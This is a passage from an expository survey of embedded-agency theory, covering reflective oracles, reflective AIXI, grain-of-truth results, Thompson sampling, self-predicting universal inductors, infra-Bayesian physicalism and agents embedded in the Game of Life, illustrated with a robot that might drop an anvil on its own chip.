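Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of a certain kind, such as whether a given program halts. Their reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can flip coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a machine $T$, given an input $x$, prints a 1 with a probability greater than a fraction $p$.

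For each machine and input, the answers must agree with a single number $q$ that satisfies

$$P(T(x)=1)\;\le\; q\;\le\; 1-P(T(x)=0).$$

The oracle answers yes if $p$ is below $q$ and no if $p$ is above it. If $p$ equals $q$, the oracle may answer at random.

If $T$ always prints a 0 or a 1, then $q$ is exactly the probability of a 1. If this probability is 0.7, the oracle returns yes at 1/2, no at 3/4, yes at 5/8, and so on. Each answer halves the interval that contains $q$, so ten queries determine it to within about 0.001. This procedure uses only the description of $T$ and never runs $T$. Each of two players can therefore find out how the other is likely to act without starting an endless chain of simulations.

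A machine built to contradict the oracle would query it on whether the machine itself will print a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| Oracle's answer | Probability that the machine prints 1 | Is the answer allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0 | No, it should always be no |
| Always no | 1 | No, it should always be yes |
| Yes 70 per cent of the time | 0.3 | No, it should always be no |
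| Yes half the time | 0.5 | Yes |

A fair coin flip is the only consistent answer. The machine then prints each bit with probability 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random in that case. Other machines can estimate this probability as closely as they like, since the oracle answers yes when asked whether it is above 0.49 and no when asked whether it is above 0.51. But they can't confirm that it is exactly 1/2, so they can't use that fact to construct a new contradiction.

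Plotting the true probability that the contrary machine prints a 1 against the claimed probability $q$ shows why a consistent answer exists. If $q$ is below 1/2, the oracle answers no and the true probability is 1. If $q$ is above 1/2, the true probability is 0. At exactly 1/2, the oracle may say yes with any probability, so the true probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The graph therefore runs along the top, drops vertically at 1/2 and continues along the bottom. The vertical part crosses the diagonal, where the claimed and true probabilities are equal. Without random answers, the graph would have a gap at 1/2 and never meet the diagonal.

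The general proof applies this idea to all machines together. It uses a table that lists a claimed probability for every machine and an answer for every query. A revision of the table is permitted if each answer agrees with the claimed probabilities and each new probability agrees with the machine's next step. For example, if the next step is a fair coin flip, the new probability is the average of the claims for the two possible results. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as extended by Ky Fan, guarantees that some table is a permitted revision of itself, and this table is a reflective oracle.

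The oracle has some freedom in setting $q$ when a machine may run forever. If a machine prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never prints anything, $q$ may lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. The oracle therefore doesn't have to reveal whether a machine halts.

### AIXI with a reflective oracle

Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor applied the idea to AIXI in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015). The hypotheses of their agent, reflective AIXI, are machines that may consult a reflective oracle. A mixture of these hypotheses can itself be such a machine. To produce the next percept, the mixture draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and lets it generate a history. If that history differs from the real one, the mixture starts again.

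The diagonal argument no longer defeats such a predictor. A machine can still query the oracle about whether the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2 and print the opposite bit, but this machine is now one of the predictor's hypotheses. If the forecast were anything other than 1/2, the less likely bit would certainly come next. Since the predictor learns the true probabilities, its forecasts must eventually be exactly 1/2. The oracle then answers at random, and the machine's output becomes a sequence of coin flips, for which 1/2 is the correct forecast.

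The oracle also helps the agent to choose between actions. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be the values of two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A machine can be written that prints $\alpha$ with probability

$$\tfrac12\,\bigl[V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\bigr]$$

and $\beta$ otherwise. The agent asks whether $\alpha$ has a probability greater than 1/2. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.6 and $\beta$ 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the agent may take either one. The agent therefore avoids the problem of ties, because it doesn't need to know whether there is one.

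The agent's policy is therefore another machine with access to the oracle. If several such agents play a computable game, the game and the other players together also form such a machine, and each agent gives it a positive weight.

Even an environment that rewards the agent for departing from its own policy can now be a hypothesis. Suppose that at each step the environment runs the agent's policy again and gives a reward of 1 if the result differs from the action the agent took. An agent that knew this and usually went left would do better by going right, and vice versa. The only consistent policy is to choose left or right with equal probability, which gives an average reward of 1/2 per step.

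Reflective AIXI can therefore learn about agents like itself. But its hypotheses still receive its actions as input, and it plans as though nothing could change its policy. It could represent a twin that makes worse choices after a blow to its chip, while assuming that such a blow would not make its own choices worse.

### Learning to play unknown games

The fixed-point proof doesn't show how to approximate a reflective oracle, and at first it seemed that such an oracle might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that there is a limit-computable one, which they built from an infinite sequence of partial oracles. With this oracle, the agent's hypotheses are all limit computable, and they include every computable environment that never ends as well as some uncomputable ones.

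Leike and his co-authors also wanted the agents to learn to play well. A grain of truth isn't enough for that, because a dogmatic prior can still keep a player from ever trying the best move. They therefore used Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Each period lasts until the rewards beyond it make up only a small fraction of the total.

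Agents of this kind learn to play any computable game, even if they don't know its rules or that there are other players. For every ε, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of the best response tends to 1. The agents' policies are limit computable.

But Thompson sampling makes the anvil more dangerous. Suppose the scrap-sorting robot assigns probability 0.1 to its percepts continuing after the impact. AIXI would leave the anvil alone, because 0.1 is below its threshold of 5/9. A Thompson sampler has a 10 per cent chance in each period of drawing a hypothesis on which its percepts continue, and if it draws one, it drops the anvil. If it learns nothing from sparing the chip, it has about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten periods. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that an incapacitated agent can still be optimal in this sense, since every policy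 is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

The 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players in a known, repeated game. Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor solved it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They wanted to allow priors like Solomonoff's, whose weights a program can approximate only from below, but the method of drawing hypotheses until one fits doesn't work with such weights.

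The solution is a machine $Q$ that has access to its own description. To predict a player's next move, $Q$ must divide by the probability it assigned to the earlier moves, which it finds by querying the oracle about $Q$. $Q$ never runs a copy of itself, so there is no endless regress. The oracle fills in any probability missing from $Q$'s predictions. The resulting strategy belongs to the set and dominates all the others in it.

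If each player expects the others to follow this strategy and chooses a best response, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Players who care almost only about the next round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

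This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best response that doesn't involve chance, and has no reason to leave the choice to the oracle unless heads and tails have exactly the same value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that tiny random changes to the payoffs would almost certainly remove such ties and prevent convergence. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real-valued changes take the game outside their countable class, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough, through the probabilities it fills in, to make the two values exactly equal. This removes the contradiction with Foster and Young's result, but convergence in matching pennies still depends on an exact tie that real payoffs would probably break.

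John Nachbar had proved another impossibility result. One condition is that for every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the original takes with at least some fixed probability. A strategy based on the contrary machine has no such counterpart. At step $t$, it queries the oracle for the action of the $t$-th machine on a list and takes the opposite action. Every deterministic strategy in the set is somewhere on the list, and at the step matching its position, it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes.

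### Predicting the agent and its environment together

Reflective AIXI's hypotheses describe other agents but treat its own policy as separate. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues instead use hypotheses about whole universes. Like Joint AIXI's, these hypotheses predict the agent's actions and percepts together. They look for a class that contains every computable universe, every universe in which such agents interact with a computable environment, and as few other uncomputable universes as possible.

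A reflective oracle provides one such class. Meulemans and colleagues constructed a second, based on what they call a reflective universal inductor. This is a mixture $\rho$ over machines that can query an oracle about $\rho$ itself. For a history $h$, a possible next bit $b$ and a fraction $p$, the oracle returns yes if $\rho(b\mid h)>p$ and no if $\rho(b\mid h)<p$, and it may return a random answer if the two are equal. The definition is circular, because $\rho$ depends on the oracle's answers, but they proved that a consistent solution exists.

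| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query asks | How likely is this machine to print a 1? | What probability does $\rho$ give to the next bit? |
| Machines that never print the next bit | Their missing probability goes to 0 and 1 in some arbitrary way | Their probability stays missing |
| Priors | Each agent may have its own | All agents share one |
| Queries for each bit of output | No limit | Each machine must fix a limit before its first query |
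| Planning | Endless future | Finitely many steps, though the number may grow |

Missing probability was one way for AIXI to represent its death. With the inductor, it can still mean that the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist. With a reflective oracle, however, every hypothesis predicts another percept. A program might simulate the robot's room until the anvil lands and then never print anything more. The oracle may fill the gap with blank pictures and zero reward, or with the highest possible reward forever. Whether the robot drops the anvil can therefore depend on the oracle as well as on the universal machine. The oracle's choice does not harm predictions in worlds that keep producing percepts, but the robot's percepts may stop when the anvil lands.

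The limit on queries rules out exact planning with the inductor, because computing an exact value can take infinitely many queries. The agents instead plan a finite number of steps ahead and use their predictions of their own behaviour after that. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the agents' long-run behaviour becomes nearly optimal by their own beliefs if the number of steps grows without limit and the errors in their calculations shrink to zero. They also constructed a computable environment and a universal machine for which this result fails when the number of steps is fixed. Their counterexample also covers Self-AIXI, which disproves the conjecture that Self-AIXI avoids such failures in all but exotic classes.

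However, longer planning brings back the problem of the red button that damages the agent's processor. An agent that plans only its next action can learn to expect the bad pulls that follow. An agent that plans four steps ahead assumes it will choose the best pull each time, so it presses red. This isn't a mistake by the convergence theorem's standard, which measures the agent's success by the same kind of calculation.

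### When an agent meets its copy

Meulemans and colleagues base their case for cooperation between copies on the fact that the universal prior gives more weight to worlds with similar agents. They measure the similarity between an agent and its environment by comparing the prior probability of the pair with what it would be if the two were independent. Suppose the agent's policy and an environment that contains a copy of it each take 1,000 bits to describe separately. Together they might take only 1,020, because the description can reuse the policy's program. The similarity is then about 980 bits, ignoring constants. They proved that for every universal machine and any given number of bits, some agent and environment have a similarity above that number.

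The theorem about long-run behaviour shows that the agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is close to the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions reveal. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes, and the theorem does not guarantee that the agents will cooperate.

Suppose two copies have defected against each other for a thousand rounds. Each is nearly certain to get 1 by defecting again. Let $c$ be the probability a copy assigns to the other cooperating if it cooperates itself. Considering only the next round, cooperation has an expected payoff of $2c$, so a copy cooperates if $c$ is above 1/2. If the copies always act alike, the correct value of $c$ is 1. But a thousand rounds of mutual defection may give little evidence about what the other copy would do if one cooperated, and copies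 that start with $c$ at 0.4 may go on defecting forever.

A dogmatic prior can cause this too, and Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that embedded agents may be more vulnerable to such priors. AIXI may avoid an action because it believes the action would cause a disaster. An embedded agent may avoid an action for that reason, or because taking it would be evidence that its world has low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic policy, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. So although similarity gives copies a reason to cooperate, how they behave still depends on the prior.

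### Many oracles and free computation

Different reflective oracles can lead the same agents to behave differently. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. Each asks the oracle whether the other will keep left with probability greater than 1/2, and keeps left if the answer is yes. With one oracle both always keep left, with another both always keep right, and with a third each chooses at random, so they collide half the time. All three oracles are consistent, and the definition doesn't determine which one the drivers use.

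The drivers must also consult the same oracle. If one consults an oracle under which both keep left, and the other consults one under which both keep right, they will collide. Meulemans and colleagues describe a shared oracle as a kind of "precomputed consistency" between agents. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of one mind. It is easier to justify for a single agent that uses the oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

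The choice of oracle also affects which hypotheses the agent can consider. For any probability measure over sequences, some reflective oracle makes it computable, for instance by using that measure to fill in the output of a machine that never prints anything. No single oracle makes every measure computable, because there are only countably many machines. Every computable measure is available with every reflective oracle, but nobody knows whether any uncomputable measure is too.

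An oracle also answers immediately, however much calculation the answer would require, so the agents keep AIXI's assumption that thinking uses no time or electricity. A computer could approximate the limit-computable oracle, but it would have to act on guesses that may later change. Meulemans and colleagues think any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth, and they leave open how badly this would affect the agent's predictions.

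### Bits on the world's tape

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring removed free computation by making the agent a string of bits on the world's tape. There are no separate actions or percepts, because the bits and the rest of the world affect each other through the same rules that govern everything else.

Let $\pi_t$ be the bits in the agent's place at step $t$. The designers choose only the first string, $\pi_1$, which may have at most $l$ bits. After that, the world determines how the bits change. In slightly simplified form, the value of what has happened up to step $t$ is

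$$V(\pi_{1:t})=\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi_{1:t})\,\bigl[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1})+V(\pi_{1:t+1})\bigr]$$

where $\rho$ contains the designers' beliefs about the world, $u$ is the utility they assign to a history of the bits, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The best agent is the first string with the highest value.

This formula needs no special rule for the anvil. Suppose that the designers know how the world works and compare three programs for the robot over 100 steps. One sorts scrap and earns 0.5 a step, or 50 in total. Another drops the anvil at once, which turns its bits into garbage, and earns nothing. A third would find a perfect plan after 40 billion years of calculation, so it also earns nothing in the first 100 steps. The formula selects the program that sorts scrap. Damage and slow thinking lower a program's total because both affect what happens to the bits.

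The formula illustrates Wyeth and Hutter's objection that the model assumes too little. It defines the best program by its consequences but doesn't specify how such a program would learn or make decisions. There are about $2.5\times10^{30}$ strings of up to 100 bits, and the formula provides no way to find the best one except by comparing their values. It also leaves the choice to designers who are outside the world and have all the time they need. AIXI's formula, in contrast, describes how an agent should update its beliefs and make plans, which programmers can try to approximate. Orseau and Ring's definition is a more realistic standard for judging an agent but offers less guidance for building one.

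### Which programs the world is running

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) proposes a theory with more structure. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent plans for the worst distribution in the set, much as Wyeth and Hutter's agent does when it interprets missing probability as ignorance. "Physicalism" means that hypotheses describe the world without giving the agent's percepts a special place. Each hypothesis relates possible states of the physical world to possible outputs of programs. The agent can be uncertain about the outputs as well as the physical world, because it cannot run every program.

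The agent must then work out where it is in this world. Kosoy and Appel's central construction, the bridge transform, determines which programs a physical world runs. Roughly, it holds the physical state fixed and hypothetically changes a program's output. If the hypothesis rules out this combination, the physical state depends on the output, and the world counts as running the program.

A calculator displays the product of 7 and 8, and a sign has the number 56 painted on it, so both show 56. Suppose a program for multiplication returned 54 instead. A hypothesis on which the calculator displays the program's output would then not allow the screen to show 56, so the calculator is running the program. The sign is not running it, because a hypothesis on which the sign always shows 56 would still allow it to show 56.

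Naturalised induction leaves open how to tell whether something like an apricot contains a given algorithm. Under Kosoy and Appel's test for this, an apricot doesn't run a chess program if its atoms would be arranged the same way whatever move the program chose.

The agent can apply the same test to its own code. While the robot's chip works, the arm's movement depends on what the robot's program returns for the current history. After the anvil crushes the chip, nothing in the room depends on what the program would return for later histories, so the world does not run the program on them. The hypothesis can therefore describe the end of the agent's computation as a physical event, which AIXI's hypotheses cannot do.

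The result of the test depends on how a hypothesis describes the world. One hypothesis might list everything the calculator will ever display without mentioning multiplication. It would make the same predictions as a rule for multiplication, but according to it, the calculator runs no program. The agent needs a preference for simplicity to reject such lists. If each display takes 10 bits to record, a list of 1,000 displays takes 10,000 bits, while a rule for multiplication might take a few hundred.

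The theory also restricts what an agent can value. The test can establish that a world runs a program, but it never rules out that the world also runs others. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it must never value a world less merely because more programs run in it. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. An agent could want the world to run a simulation of a happy life, but it could not prefer that a simulation of a painful life not run. Many people have preferences of the second kind, so this is a serious drawback.

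### An agent inside the Game of Life

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) places the agent inside a larger computable world. Its example is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's colour depends only on its own previous colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules can simulate any computer. An agent in this world is a finite group of cells, with some serving as its inputs, some as its outputs and the rest as its memory.

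In this model, the agent must be smaller than its world. Calculating the colours of a 10-by-10 block (100 cells) after 100 steps may require the present colours of a 210-by-210 block (44,100 cells), because influences can travel one cell per step from every side. A larger agent can store more, but never the entire world. AIXI has no such limit because both it and its environment are unbounded.

Lewandowski and colleagues also recover a boundary between agent and environment. If everything outside can affect the agent's memory only through its input cells, the agent is equivalent to one that interacts with a separate, partly observable environment. But this boundary is part of the world's physics, so harmful influences must also cross it. If a moving pattern of cells reaches the agent and scrambles its memory, the pattern counts as an input and the scrambling as the agent's response. An anvil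 would likewise be an input that turns the agent into something that no longer works. Learning and damage follow the same rules, since both are changes that inputs make to memory.

Lewandowski and colleagues use this model to study agents that must keep learning because they are too small to find a final solution. They propose a goal called interactivity, which favours behaviour that becomes more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's own experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. In experiments, they measured interactivity by how much continued learning reduced an agent's prediction errors, compared with a version that had stopped learning. Deep linear networks, whose layers only add and scale their inputs, achieved more interactivity when they were larger, while deep nonlinear networks sustained it poorly.

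Interactivity doesn't require an external reward, so an agent could score well on it without doing anything useful for its designers. A robot that sought interactivity would have a reason to keep its memory working, because it couldn't learn with a crushed memory chip. But to know not to drop an anvil on that chip, it would first have to discover that anvils crush chips.
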